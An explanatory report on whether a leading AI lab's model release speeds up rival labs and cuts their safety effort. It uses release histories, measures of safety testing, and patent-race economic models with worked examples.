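# Does a frontier AI model release speed up rival labs and cut their safety effort?

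## What the question asks and how an answer could be measured

A few companies train the most capable AI models, and each watches what the others release. When one releases a model that beats the rest, its rivals may speed up, carry on as planned, specialise or give up, and they may test their own next models more or less carefully. A common worry about AI is that every strong release makes all the other companies go faster and put less effort into safety. That is a causal claim made up of several smaller claims, which can each be true or false independently.

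One case began in November 2025, when Google released its Gemini 3 Pro model. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Ten days later, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2. This looks like a lab speeding up in response to a leading rival, but OpenAI denied it, and the denial is at least partly plausible.

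### The labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains models as capable, or nearly as capable, as the best available. The leader is the lab with the most capable model at a given time, and every other lab is a follower.

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model first on its composite index of capability tests in November 2026, with 65 points. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks its GPT-6.2 Astra first that month on a different benchmark, built around high-value work such as chip design and finance. Google, which makes Gemini, is third. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model followed with 50 points, against 58 for the leader. Meta, which owns Facebook,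 launched its Muse Wonder models in October and claimed rough parity with Anthropic and OpenAI (The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai mostly publish their models' weights, the numbers people need to run a model themselves. The best model from these three, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 on the same index in October, before Moonshot had published its weights.

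Two reasonable benchmarks had different leaders in the same month. It is only clear who leads when the gap is bigger than the disagreement between tests, and often the gap is not that big.

### From training to public release

A lab launches a model in several stages, sometimes months apart, and a rival could react to any stage it can see.

Training comes before release and does not always lead to it. OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra but held it back in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems, quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

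Labs also use their models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). This matters for the race because labs use their new models to do AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model widely in the later stages of developing that model, and that the company reported a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from it. A lab can therefore pull ahead well before it releases anything. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal use shapes which products come out and when, and outsiders cannot inspect it.

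METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, provides a rough measure of the gap between public models and labs' internal ones. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For February and March 2026, it put the best public models at about 12 hours and the labs' internal models at probably 16 or more, according to the summary in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The gap may grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that 20 researchers gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Half of them expected labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public deployment.

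A lab can announce a model before releasing it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discussed an upcoming model named Astra and its possible hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, the day International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Rivals therefore had at least 16 days to react to the model before they could use it.

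A release begins when people outside the company get access, even if there are only a few of them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a limited "pre-release" that gives a new model to cyber defenders while attackers stay one generation behind, with Mythos Preview as its main case. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6 in a similar way and approve access customer by customer. Public release, when anyone can sign up and try the model, came in July.

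### Research pace, release date and safety effort

A leading lab's release could change a rival's pace of research, the date of its next release, and its safety effort. Pace of research means how soon the rival reaches a given level of capability. Safety effort means the time, staff and computing power it devotes to making a model safe and checking that it is, and the strictness of its safety rules.

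These don't have to move together, though people often talk as if they did. OpenAI executives said that outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks by launch day. Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean the company had finished the model before Altman declared the code red. If so, the code red could have changed the launch date, but it could not have sped up the research behind the model.

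Research can also slow while releases continue. In the same August announcement, OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It still released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later. Safety effort can also change independently of the pace of releases. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other. Anthropic said that its model, Claude Opus 5.5, had gone through the company's most rigorous alignment testing so far, which checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026). That is the company's own description, but it could be accurate.

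A lab that releases a model three months earlier than planned has to take that time from training, refinement, product work or safety testing. If it is trying to beat a strong rival, it can hardly cut back on the steps that make its model good. Product work and testing are therefore the likelier places to cut, and only cuts to testing are a safety problem. A study of testing periods would miss a slower loss of safety effort, in which the lab tests this model as carefully as ever but gives next year's new staff and chips to capability research instead of safety research.

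### Acceleration is a comparison

A release accelerates a rival if the rival reaches a capability, or releases a model, earlier than it would have without that release. Let *T* be the date the rival releases its model and *T*₀ the date it would have done so if the leader had held back. The acceleration is *T*₀ − *T*, but only *T* can be observed.

Observers can see only the interval between the two releases, which is not the same as the acceleration. Suppose the leader releases on 1 March and the follower on 22 March. The same 21-day interval could follow from a speed-up, no effect or a delay. If the follower had planned to release on 5 April, the leader's release accelerated it by 14 days. If it had planned for 22 March all along, the acceleration is zero. If it had planned for 15 March but spent another week improving its model after seeing the leader's, the leader's release delayed it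 by seven days.

Expectations make this worse because a follower can respond to a release before it happens. A follower that hears in January about a March launch may rush out its own model in February to get there first, which economists call preemption.

The fact that one lab released a model soon after another shows very little about whether the first release sped up the second. Labs buy chips from the same few suppliers, and a new generation of chips reaches many of them in the same season, with new models following some months later. Developer conferences and year-end sales also lead labs to launch in the same weeks. Labs make most of the decisions behind a model, such as what to train and on how many chips, months before the launch. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on 22 September. Neither can have built its model in response to the other's release that morning, although either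 could have chosen the date in response to the other's plans.

Governments also affect when models are available. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at Washington's request, and that Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all users after a US export control order of 12 June. It would therefore be a serious mistake to treat that summer's release dates as a record of labs reacting to one another.

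Even good release data can leave it unclear whether labs are reacting to each other. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines 30 frontier model versions, eight of them from Anthropic, the leading developer in its data, and finds that Anthropic's median release came one week after a rival's. The paper interprets this as a leader responding to its rivals, but acknowledges that its accounting cannot separate such responses from the rivals' own gains. Labs that release often, on similar schedules, could produce the same figure without reacting to anyone. In the paper's own model of two evenly matched developers who time their releases strategically, the two never release in the same month, so close release dates may not even be a sign of a strategic response.

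### What better evidence looks like

Since *T*₀ is out of reach, the next best thing is evidence about what the rival had been planning. From strongest to weakest, it comes in these forms:

1. Documents that show a changed date, such as a schedule or memo with the old date and the new one.
2. Accounts from several insiders who do not depend on each other.
3. A break in the lab's own pattern, such as a much shorter wait than usual between its models.
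4. Mere closeness in time to the leader's release.

There is evidence for GPT-5.2 at every level except the top. A memo exists, but according to Bloomberg it moved people and resources towards ChatGPT and delayed other work, such as AI agents and advertising. That account documents a change of priorities but doesn't establish whether the launch date changed.

The insider accounts do concern the launch date. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reports that OpenAI moved the launch up from later in December, and *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model. Technology sites often repeat one another, though, so several articles can rest on one or two anonymous sources. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, also said on the record that the code red had helped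 but was "not the reason" for launching that week. She had an obvious motive to say so, since companies don't want to look panicked.

9to5Mac reports that GPT-5 was released on 7 August and GPT-5.1 on 12 November, 97 days apart. GPT-5.2 followed 29 days later. The second interval is much shorter, but one earlier interval is weak evidence of a pattern. Simo also told reporters that OpenAI works on several versions at a time, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), so two consecutive versions may come from projects that overlapped.

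OpenAI most likely released a nearly finished model some days earlier than planned, perhaps a couple of weeks. The earlier release is not evidence of faster research, and employees reportedly complained about the model's quality, not its safety.

### Measuring safety effort

Safety effort is harder to see than a release date, and every available measure of it can mislead.

Days of testing are the easiest measure of safety effort to count. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and people often compare later models against that figure. But "iteration" includes ordinary product improvement, so the figure overstates the time spent on safety. A shorter testing period also doesn't always mean less safety effort, because a lab that has automated its tests may do more in a week than it once did in a month.

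Outside testers' access looks more objective. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR discloses that any company could leave the exercise silently, that companies could redact non-public information, and that METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither solid nor central. METR designed the exercise to run periodically, apart from public launches. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues that periodic testing suits misalignment risk better than testing one model on its release. That may well be right, but a periodic check will not detect a lab that rushes its tests in the two weeks before a launch.

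Outsiders can count and date published safety reports. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings with each frontier release, so a late or missing report would break that promise. But a report that appears on time can still be weak. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

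The shares of staff and computing power that go to safety would be the closest measure of the slow route described above, in which a lab shifts next year's resources, but labs rarely publish them. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer resources for safety. If a lab halves safety's share of its computing power while tripling the total, safety work still gets one and a half times as much as before. Disclosure could also intensify the race. Charnock and colleagues want labs to report how much of their computing power goes to internal models, but warn that a visible shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research.

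The last measure is a lab's written rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. These thresholds sometimes change what a lab does. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, which meant stronger safeguards. But an internal advisory group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. Labs also rewrite their rules, so a lab can lower its standards without breaking any of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updating as a standard feature of these policies, alongside conditions for halting development.

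Asking the labs directly does not solve this problem. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about its safety requirements for internal models by pointing to its published framework, which describes the policy but not the work done under it. The most convincing evidence would be several of these measures moving in the same direction at the same lab around the same rival's launch.

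### Two opposed predictions

Economists were studying races like this by the 1980s. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces this research on firms that compete to develop a technology while watching each other's progress. The research contains two ideas that have opposite implications.

One idea is that a lead discourages rivals. If the leader will probably win anyway, each extra dollar a follower spends adds less to its chance of winning, so it should spend less, move into a niche or drop out. After a launch that widens the gap, followers should then release later than planned, and some should stop competing at the frontier. The other idea is that a lead provokes rivals. A follower that is losing customers and investors has more to gain from catching up, so it should spend more and bring its release dates forward. A provoked lab also has a reason to shorten its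 safety tests, which a discouraged lab mostly lacks.

Both predictions have to beat a duller third one, which is that rivals mostly carry on with what they had already planned.

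## How a rival's effort responds when the leader moves ahead

Economists use patent-race models to study whether a lead discourages rivals or provokes them to try harder. In these models, firms spend money on research towards a discovery whose timing is uncertain, and the first firm to make it wins a prize. Their results differ, mostly because of a few assumptions, so it matters which of these hold for AI labs.

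Effort in these models is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a firm that has not yet succeeded will do so. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.5 per year waits two years on average for a success. If two firms each work at that rate, the first success takes one year on average and is equally likely to come from either firm. A higher rate costs more, and each increase usually costs more than the last because a firm runs out of good ideas and good researchers.

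### One step to the prize

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modeled identical firms that each make an upfront investment, which sets their chance of making a discovery in any given period. Each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win and must pay whether or not it does. The discovery still comes sooner, since more firms are looking for it.

*Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) assumes instead that firms pay as they go and stop once one of them has won. This reverses the earlier result, so each firm works harder when its rivals do.

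The formulas show the difference. In them, *h* is the firm's own hazard rate, *a* is its rivals' combined hazard rate, *r* is the discount rate (how much less a firm values later money), *W* is the prize, *s* is the firm's spending and *F* is a one-off entry cost.

Paying up front: expected profit = *hW* / (*a* + *h* + *r*) − *s*

Paying as you go: expected profit = (*hW* − *s*) / (*a* + *h* + *r*) − *F*

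A stronger rival reduces a firm's expected prize. If the firm pays its costs up front, they stay the same, but if it pays as it goes, its expected costs also fall because the race ends sooner. A stronger rival also lowers the value of still being in the race without having won, so the firm gains more by succeeding now.

For example, suppose that the prize is 1, the discount rate is 0.1 and an effort of *x* costs *x*²/2 per unit of time. A firm's best effort is √(*b*² + 2*b*) − *b*, where *b* is the discount rate plus the rival's effort. A firm chooses 0.36 if it has no rival and 0.58 if its rival's effort is 0.30. Two equal firms responding to each other both choose 0.70.

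AI labs have both committed and pay-as-you-go costs. Long contracts for chips and data centres commit them years ahead, but they can move staff or rent extra computing power at short notice. In the weeks after a rival's launch, a lab can mostly change only its pay-as-you-go spending, so Lee and Wilde's assumption is probably the better guide to quick reactions.

Neither model can describe a leader, though. Past work counts for nothing in them, and all the firms are level until one suddenly wins.

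### When a slight lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which past research improves a firm's chances. In its simplest version, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any given moment (its hazard rate) rises with the time it has spent on research. Both firms work at the same fixed pace, so the one that started later always has less experience, although it could still win by luck. A firm racing alone would expect a profit, but if both firms stayed to the end, each would expect to lose money. Under these assumptions, the follower quits immediately, however small the lead.

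If both firms carried on, the leader would at some point have enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a rival, and from then on it would never leave. The follower would not have reached that point yet, so it would expect a loss and drop out. Because the follower can foresee this at the start, it has no reason to spend anything, whether it is a day or a year behind.

In the model from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on factors such as how much each firm values the prize and how efficiently it makes progress.

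AI labs clearly don't behave this way, since companies that are months behind keep spending. Fudenberg and colleagues give a good reason why: the follower may be able to leapfrog, or move ahead of the leader before the race ends. In their model, a follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, and a chance of winning by luck is not enough.

A firm that is behind can overtake the leader if research has several stages and luck decides who finishes each one first, or if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. In one example with a delay, each firm can take zero, one or two steps per period, and taking two steps costs more than twice as much as taking one. Firms that are level and close enough to the finish both take two steps per period. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then continues at one step per period.

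When the follower is only one step behind, neither firm can stick to one level of effort. If the leader always chose low effort, the follower would choose high effort and catch up. But if the leader always chose high effort, the follower would quit, and the leader's extra effort would be wasted. So the leader randomises between low and high effort, and the follower between high effort and quitting. A bigger prize raises both firms' expected effort at this distance, but it doesn't bring back a firm that is two steps behind.

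The follower stays in the race because firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Halving the delay halves the largest gap at which the follower still competes, and if firms see each other's work instantly, even the smallest lead is again enough to make the follower drop out. Secrecy about progress can therefore keep followers in a race, and a launch that reveals a large lead could push some of them out.

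Uncertain learning also makes the result less extreme. In *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning* (Lippman and McCardle, 1987), the follower drops out only once the leader has a significant lead. If the firms value the invention differently, or one is better at research, even the leader may drop out.

### A race with two steps

In the models so far, the follower mostly either competes or quits. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985, published in the *Economic Journal* in 1987), Grossman and Shapiro let firms adjust their effort by any amount at any time. Each firm needs two successes, and the first only has value as a step toward the second. Each firm can see whether its rival has achieved the first.

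The example with a prize of 1, a discount rate of 0.1 and a cost of *x*²/2, where *x* is a firm's effort, extends to two steps. *V* is the value of the race to a firm. The first subscript is the firm's own number of successes and the second is its rival's, so *V*₁₀ is the value to a leader and *V*₀₁ is the value to a follower. With this cost function, a firm's best effort equals its gain from a success, which is the value of its position afterwards minus the value of its position now.

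The solution starts from the end of the race.

**Both firms have one success.** The next success wins the prize.

*V*₁₁ = (*x*₁₁ − *x*₁₁²/2) / (0.1 + 2*x*₁₁), and *x*₁₁ = 1 − *V*₁₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1.5*x*₁₁² − 0.9*x*₁₁ − 0.1 = 0. Effort is therefore 0.696, and the race is worth 0.304 to each firm.

**One firm is ahead.** The leader needs one more success to win. The follower needs one to draw level.

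Leader: *V*₁₀ = (*x*₁₀ + *x*₀₁*V*₁₁ − *x*₁₀²/2) / (0.1 + *x*₁₀ + *x*₀₁), and *x*₁₀ = 1 − *V*₁₀

Follower: *V*₀₁ = (*x*₀₁*V*₁₁ − *x*₀₁²/2) / (0.1 + *x*₁₀ + *x*₀₁), and *x*₀₁ = *V*₁₁ − *V*₀₁

The leader's effort is 0.469 and its position is worth 0.531. The follower's effort is 0.249 and its position is worth 0.055. Substituting the efforts back into the leader's equation gives (0.469 + 0.249 × 0.304 − 0.110) / 0.818 = 0.531, which matches 1 − 0.469. The follower's equation gives (0.076 − 0.031) / 0.818 = 0.055, which matches 0.304 − 0.249.

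**Neither firm has a success.** The next success gives one of them the lead.

*V*₀₀ = (*x*₀₀*V*₁₀ + *x*₀₀*V*₀₁ − *x*₀₀²/2) / (0.1 + 2*x*₀₀), and *x*₀₀ = *V*₁₀ − *V*₀₀

Each firm's effort is 0.352, and the race is worth 0.180 to each.

| Position | Effort | Spending per unit of time | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 0.35 each | 0.062 each | 50% each |
| Leader | 0.47 | 0.110 | 83% |
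| Follower | 0.25 | 0.031 | 17% |
| Level with one success each | 0.70 each | 0.242 each | 50% each |

The follower cuts its effort by 29% and its spending by half when it falls behind, which is called the discouragement effect. A success would now only bring it level, a position worth 0.30, whereas at the start a success would have given it a lead worth 0.53. The leader may also win before the follower catches up.

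The leader speeds up because it is closer to the prize. Some of this increase is unrelated to rivalry, since a firm working alone would also raise its effort after its first success, from 0.27 to 0.36.

If the follower then catches up, it nearly triples its effort and the former leader raises its own by almost half. This is the neck-and-neck effect, in which both firms have a lot to win and each works harder because the other does.

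The two firms' combined effort is 0.70 at the start, 0.72 when one is ahead and 1.39 when they are level again. The leader's breakthrough hardly changes the total, which nearly doubles when the follower catches up. This differs from the common worry that every strong release by a leader speeds up everyone else.

Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always works harder than the follower and that both speed up when the follower catches up. They could not prove that a firm slows down when it falls behind, because the leader's extra effort also gives it a reason to work harder. In their simulations, which covered a wide range of costs, prizes and discount rates, a firm never sped up after falling behind.

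In one constructed example, a rival does speed up when the leader moves ahead. Each firm can go slowly for free or quickly at a cost, and neither minds waiting. Both go slowly until one succeeds, and then both go quickly. Labs that were holding back only because their rivals were could behave like this.

The follower in the worked example never quits because a little effort costs almost nothing. AI labs, however, must spend a great deal to compete at the frontier at all. Suppose each firm also pays a fixed 0.04 per unit of time to stay in the race. Under Grossman and Shapiro's rule, the follower drops out if being level is worth less than the lowest average cost of a success. Being level is now worth 0.272 and a success costs at least 0.283 on average, so the follower quits as soon as it falls behind. The leader continues with an effort of 0.44, slightly below the 0.45 at which both firms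 started. With a fixed cost of 0.03, the follower would have stayed. Modest differences in running costs can therefore determine whether a lab that falls behind reduces its effort or leaves the race.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found the same order in a different model. The leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap shrinks. In the laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players likewise worked hardest when tied and least when behind.

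### When the follower tries harder

In the two-step race, a firm that has worked on a step for years without success is no closer to finishing it than a firm that began yesterday. Doraszelski (2003) dropped that assumption in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. In his model, a firm's hazard rate has two parts, one from its current effort and one from the knowledge it has built up, which can fade over time.

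The leader has a reason to spend less today because its stock of knowledge may produce the discovery anyway. The follower has less knowledge, so it works harder. If each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate, the follower outspends the leader in every usable case that Doraszelski computed, across hundreds of combinations of prizes, costs and rates of forgetting.

The follower usually remains less likely to win than the leader. In one simulated race, the follower starts with no knowledge and works harder than the leader throughout. Its chance of winning is 14% if the race ends very early and rises to 28% over a longer period.

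The result is weaker if knowledge has increasing returns, so that each unit helps more than the one before. A follower with little knowledge then spends less than the leader and tries to catch up only once it has enough knowledge. The follower outspent the leader at every combination of knowledge levels in only 13% of these cases. Firms also tend to respond to a rival's progress by spending more if they have a lot of knowledge themselves and less if they have little.

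Whether the leader works harder than the follower depends largely on whether knowledge can replace current effort or only makes it more productive. Doraszelski adds the two together, so a firm with enough knowledge could stop working and still win. If he multiplied them instead, the leader would gain more from each hour of work, and the model's prediction would shift back towards leaders working harder than followers.

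Multiplication seems closer to how AI research works. A lab cannot stop training models and wait for its past work to produce the next one. Labs also use their best internal models for research, so a lead can make current effort more productive. But AI knowledge goes out of date quickly, which hurts the lab with the most of it. Overall, AI leaders seem unlikely to relax because they are ahead. It is more plausible that a follower with plenty of knowledge, such as Google, would respond to a setback by spending more.

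### Prizes for second place

All the numbers in the two-step example are based on a winner-take-all race. In such a race, competition is very tense when rivals are level, because a small difference in timing decides who gets everything, and being behind is discouraging.

Doraszelski also varied what the loser earns by imitating the winner. As the loser's payoff rises towards the winner's, firms spend less. If the payoffs are equal, the race becomes a waiting game in which each firm would like the other to pay for the discovery.

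However, it matters how the runner-up gets its money. In one version of the two-step example, the runner-up copies the winner and immediately collects a second-place prize worth 0.5. In another, it has to complete its remaining steps before collecting the 0.5.

| Effort of each firm | Winner takes all | 0.5 for copying | 0.5 for finishing second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
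| Leader | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Follower | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Level with one success each | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Rewarding second place makes firms work less when they are level, but its effect on a follower depends on whether the follower has to finish its own project to collect the reward. If the loser can copy the winner for free, every firm works less, and a firm that falls behind cuts its effort by 36%, compared with 29% in a winner-take-all race. If the loser has to finish, the follower works harder than in the winner-take-all race, and a firm that falls behind cuts its effort by only 11%.

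AI labs are somewhere in between. A lab in second or third place can still find plenty of customers if it has a good model, and imitation lowers the cost of building one but doesn't eliminate it. This is probably a large part of why so many followers keep competing.

### Races without a finish line

A new AI model gives its maker some months of advantage before somebody releases a better one. Economists also have models of this continuing competition, in which firms earn money throughout and keep releasing better products.

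*A Theory of Rivalry*, an unfinished draft by Rasmusen (1989), describes two firms that earn more in each period when they are ahead. Both work hardest when they are level, and the leader works harder than the follower in every period except the last. A follower that catches up earns more but also enters an expensive contest with an equal. A leader that stays ahead keeps its earnings and avoids that contest, so it has more reason to work hard now.

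*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) points out that many models of repeated races contain the same two effects. When firms are level, they compete their profits away, so both want to get ahead. Economists call this escaping competition. When the gap is wide, the follower is discouraged and the leader has less to fear.

The best-known paper in this tradition, by Aghion and co-authors (2005), combined the effects to explain why innovation might rise and then fall as competition gets tougher, in an inverted U. Competition here means how much firms undercut each other when they sell similar products. When it is weak, evenly matched firms earn comfortable profits, and slightly more competition gives them a reason to pull ahead. When it is already fierce, firms do not stay level for long, so most industries have a leader and a laggard, and tougher competition reduces what the laggard would gain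 by catching up.

A price war between AI labs could therefore give the leading labs a stronger reason to get ahead of each other, while making catching up less rewarding for labs further behind.

Andrews cites a 2004 model by Hörner in which effort need not be highest when firms are close, and explains that two assumptions rule this out in *Two Ways to the Top*. One is that a single success takes the follower past the leader. The other is that research costs the follower more per unit of effort the further behind it is, because it has to build up skills the leader already has.

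In Andrews's model, followers can also try an unconventional approach that is less likely to work but costs the same however far behind they are. A follower switches to it once the gap is large enough, and from then on a growing gap no longer reduces its effort. If the unconventional approach becomes cheaper, falling behind does less harm, so both firms work less hard even when they are close. A lab that gives up on building the best general model and bets on an unusual method or a specialised product would be making this switch.

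The assumption about rising costs is doubtful for AI. Piazza and Zheng (2019), in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, justify it by arguing that a more advanced leader is harder to overtake without paying for its patented knowledge. In their model, leaders innovate to increase their advantage. But AI labs do not generally pay rivals for permission to build a better model, and later labs can often reach a given capability more cheaply than the first one did. If costs don't rise, rivals have one less reason to reduce their effort when the leader moves ahead.

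The leader may also have less reason to innovate, because a better model would replace some of its own sales, while a follower has few sales to lose. *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect* (Parra, 2019) finds that this makes leaders invest less than followers, unless patents are so strong that followers expect to compensate the leader for its lost profits. AI labs have no such protection. But an AI lead usually lasts only a few months, so the leader has little profit to protect and the effect is probably small.

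### Which assumptions fit AI labs

In the two-step race, each firm knows immediately when the other has moved ahead. AI labs see each other's releases but not the internal use that comes before them, so by the time a release reveals one step, the leader may have taken another. This is closer to the race with delayed information, in which followers that are slightly behind keep competing because they might get ahead without the leader knowing.

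The ordinary business of selling AI models resembles a repeated race, in which labs are less likely to quit or sprint all-out than in a race for one prize. The resemblance is weaker if a lab's leaders believe that the first company to automate AI research will get a permanent advantage. They would then act as if they were in a race for one prize, even if they are wrong.

Imitation is fairly easy because followers can learn from a strong release without repeating all the work behind it. This lets them catch up with less work and shortens leads. In the models, that should make followers less discouraged by being behind. It also reduces the reward for leading.

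Nearly all models of a leader and a follower include only those two competitors, but AI has more than two labs. Anthropic and OpenAI are close together at the top, and several other labs are further back. The same launch could push the top labs to work harder and discourage one further back. If a lab dropped out, the leader would still have other rivals and could not reduce its effort.

Labs' budgets are less flexible than those in the models. Firms in the two-step race model change their effort instantly. Labs can reassign people in a day, as OpenAI's code red did, but they cannot add a data centre that quickly. So a reaction should show up first in priorities and release dates, and only much later in the total amount of research.

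In these models, firms can pay for any worthwhile effort, but real labs often depend on investors. A lab that falls behind may want to spend more but be unable to raise the money. It may also spend more than the models predict, because investors would take cutbacks as a sign that it has given up. Google and Meta can ignore this pressure for longer than a start-up can because they have other profitable businesses.

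### Predictions by size of gap

To test any of this, we can reasonably define a "step" as the improvement a lab normally makes with one major release. Two labs are then nearly level if either could take the lead with its next release. A follower is moderately behind if it would need one very good release to catch up, and far behind if it would need at least two even if the leader made no progress.

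| Gap after the launch | Expected response of the follower | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly level | More effort, and the leader also works harder | Staff move to the main model, and both labs release more often |
| Moderate | Less effort in the two-step race, more if the follower has enough knowledge and money | Rich, experienced labs push on while weaker ones slow down |
| Large | Much less effort, dropping out or a long shot | Longer waits between frontier models, specialised products or unusual methods |

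Whether a launch narrows or widens the gap matters as much as the gap's size. A launch that brings a follower level should speed up both labs, while one that takes the leader further ahead should speed up its followers less, or slow them down. If OpenAI was ahead before Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, its code red was a leader's response to a rival that had caught up, as the two-step race predicts. In that case, the code red would not be evidence that a leader's launch speeds up its followers.

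The leader's behaviour is another way to test these models. In most of them, the leader should ease off when its closest rival drops out. In Doraszelski's model, it can also ease off while the rival is still trying to catch up. A leader that slowed down in that situation would therefore be evidence that knowledge matters in the way the model assumes.

The discouragement and neck-and-neck effects are predictions about a lab's effort, which release dates reflect only roughly. A discouraged lab might even release a model early to earn some revenue before the model looks weak. Decisions to buy more chips or start a larger training run would be better evidence of effort. If followers respond about equally whether they are a month or a year behind, neither effect can explain much of what they do.

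## What a release reveals and hands over to rivals

In the models above, a success only moves a firm closer to the prize, which is roughly what happens when a lab keeps an advance for internal use. A release can also show rivals how many people want the product, prove that a capability is achievable, give them something to copy, and draw money and researchers into the whole field. Any of these can make a follower work harder, or get more from the same work, even as it falls behind.

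Some of these effects require a public release, while others require only an announcement. The difference matters to a lab that launches quietly or admits only a few customers in the hope of not speeding up its rivals.

### How much demand there is

Rival labs can't judge the size of the market for a new kind of product until someone releases it and customers use it. ChatGPT is the usual example. Its launch in November 2022 showed rivals that a simple chat window could attract a huge audience within weeks. They learned little about the technology, because ChatGPT ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series and business customers could already use similar models.

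The two-step race can include this effect. With the same costs and discount rate as before, both firms expect a prize of 1 and start with an effort of 0.35. One firm then has its first success, and both firms learn from it that the prize is really 2.

**Both firms have one success.**

*V*₁₁ = (2*x*₁₁ − *x*₁₁²/2) / (0.1 + 2*x*₁₁), and *x*₁₁ = 2 − *V*₁₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1.5*x*₁₁² − 1.9*x*₁₁ − 0.2 = 0. Effort is therefore 1.3644, and being level is worth 0.6356 to each firm.

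**One firm is ahead.**

Leader: *V*₁₀ = (2*x*₁₀ + *x*₀₁*V*₁₁ − *x*₁₀²/2) / (0.1 + *x*₁₀ + *x*₀₁), and *x*₁₀ = 2 − *V*₁₀

Follower: *V*₀₁ = (*x*₀₁*V*₁₁ − *x*₀₁²/2) / (0.1 + *x*₁₀ + *x*₀₁), and *x*₀₁ = *V*₁₁ − *V*₀₁

The leader's effort is 0.8587 and the follower's is 0.5034. Substituting these into the follower's equation gives (0.3200 − 0.1267) / 1.4621 = 0.1322, which matches 0.6356 − 0.5034.

So the follower raises its effort from 0.35 to 0.50, whereas with a prize of 1 it would have cut its effort to 0.25. It also doubles its spending, although its chance of winning is still only 18%. The prize doesn't have to double for the follower to speed up. Any prize above about 1.4 is enough, and at about 1.4 the good news and the discouragement cancel out.

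A bigger prize can also keep a firm in the race. With a fixed cost of 0.04 and a prize of 1, the follower quits as soon as it falls behind. If the prize is 2 and the fixed cost is unchanged, being level with the leader is worth 0.62, far more than the minimum cost of a success (0.28), so the follower stays. News of a bigger prize could also bring in companies that had not been competing.

| Effort of each firm | Prize known to be 1 | Prize turns out to be 2 | Prize known to be 2 |
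|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Leader after its first success | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
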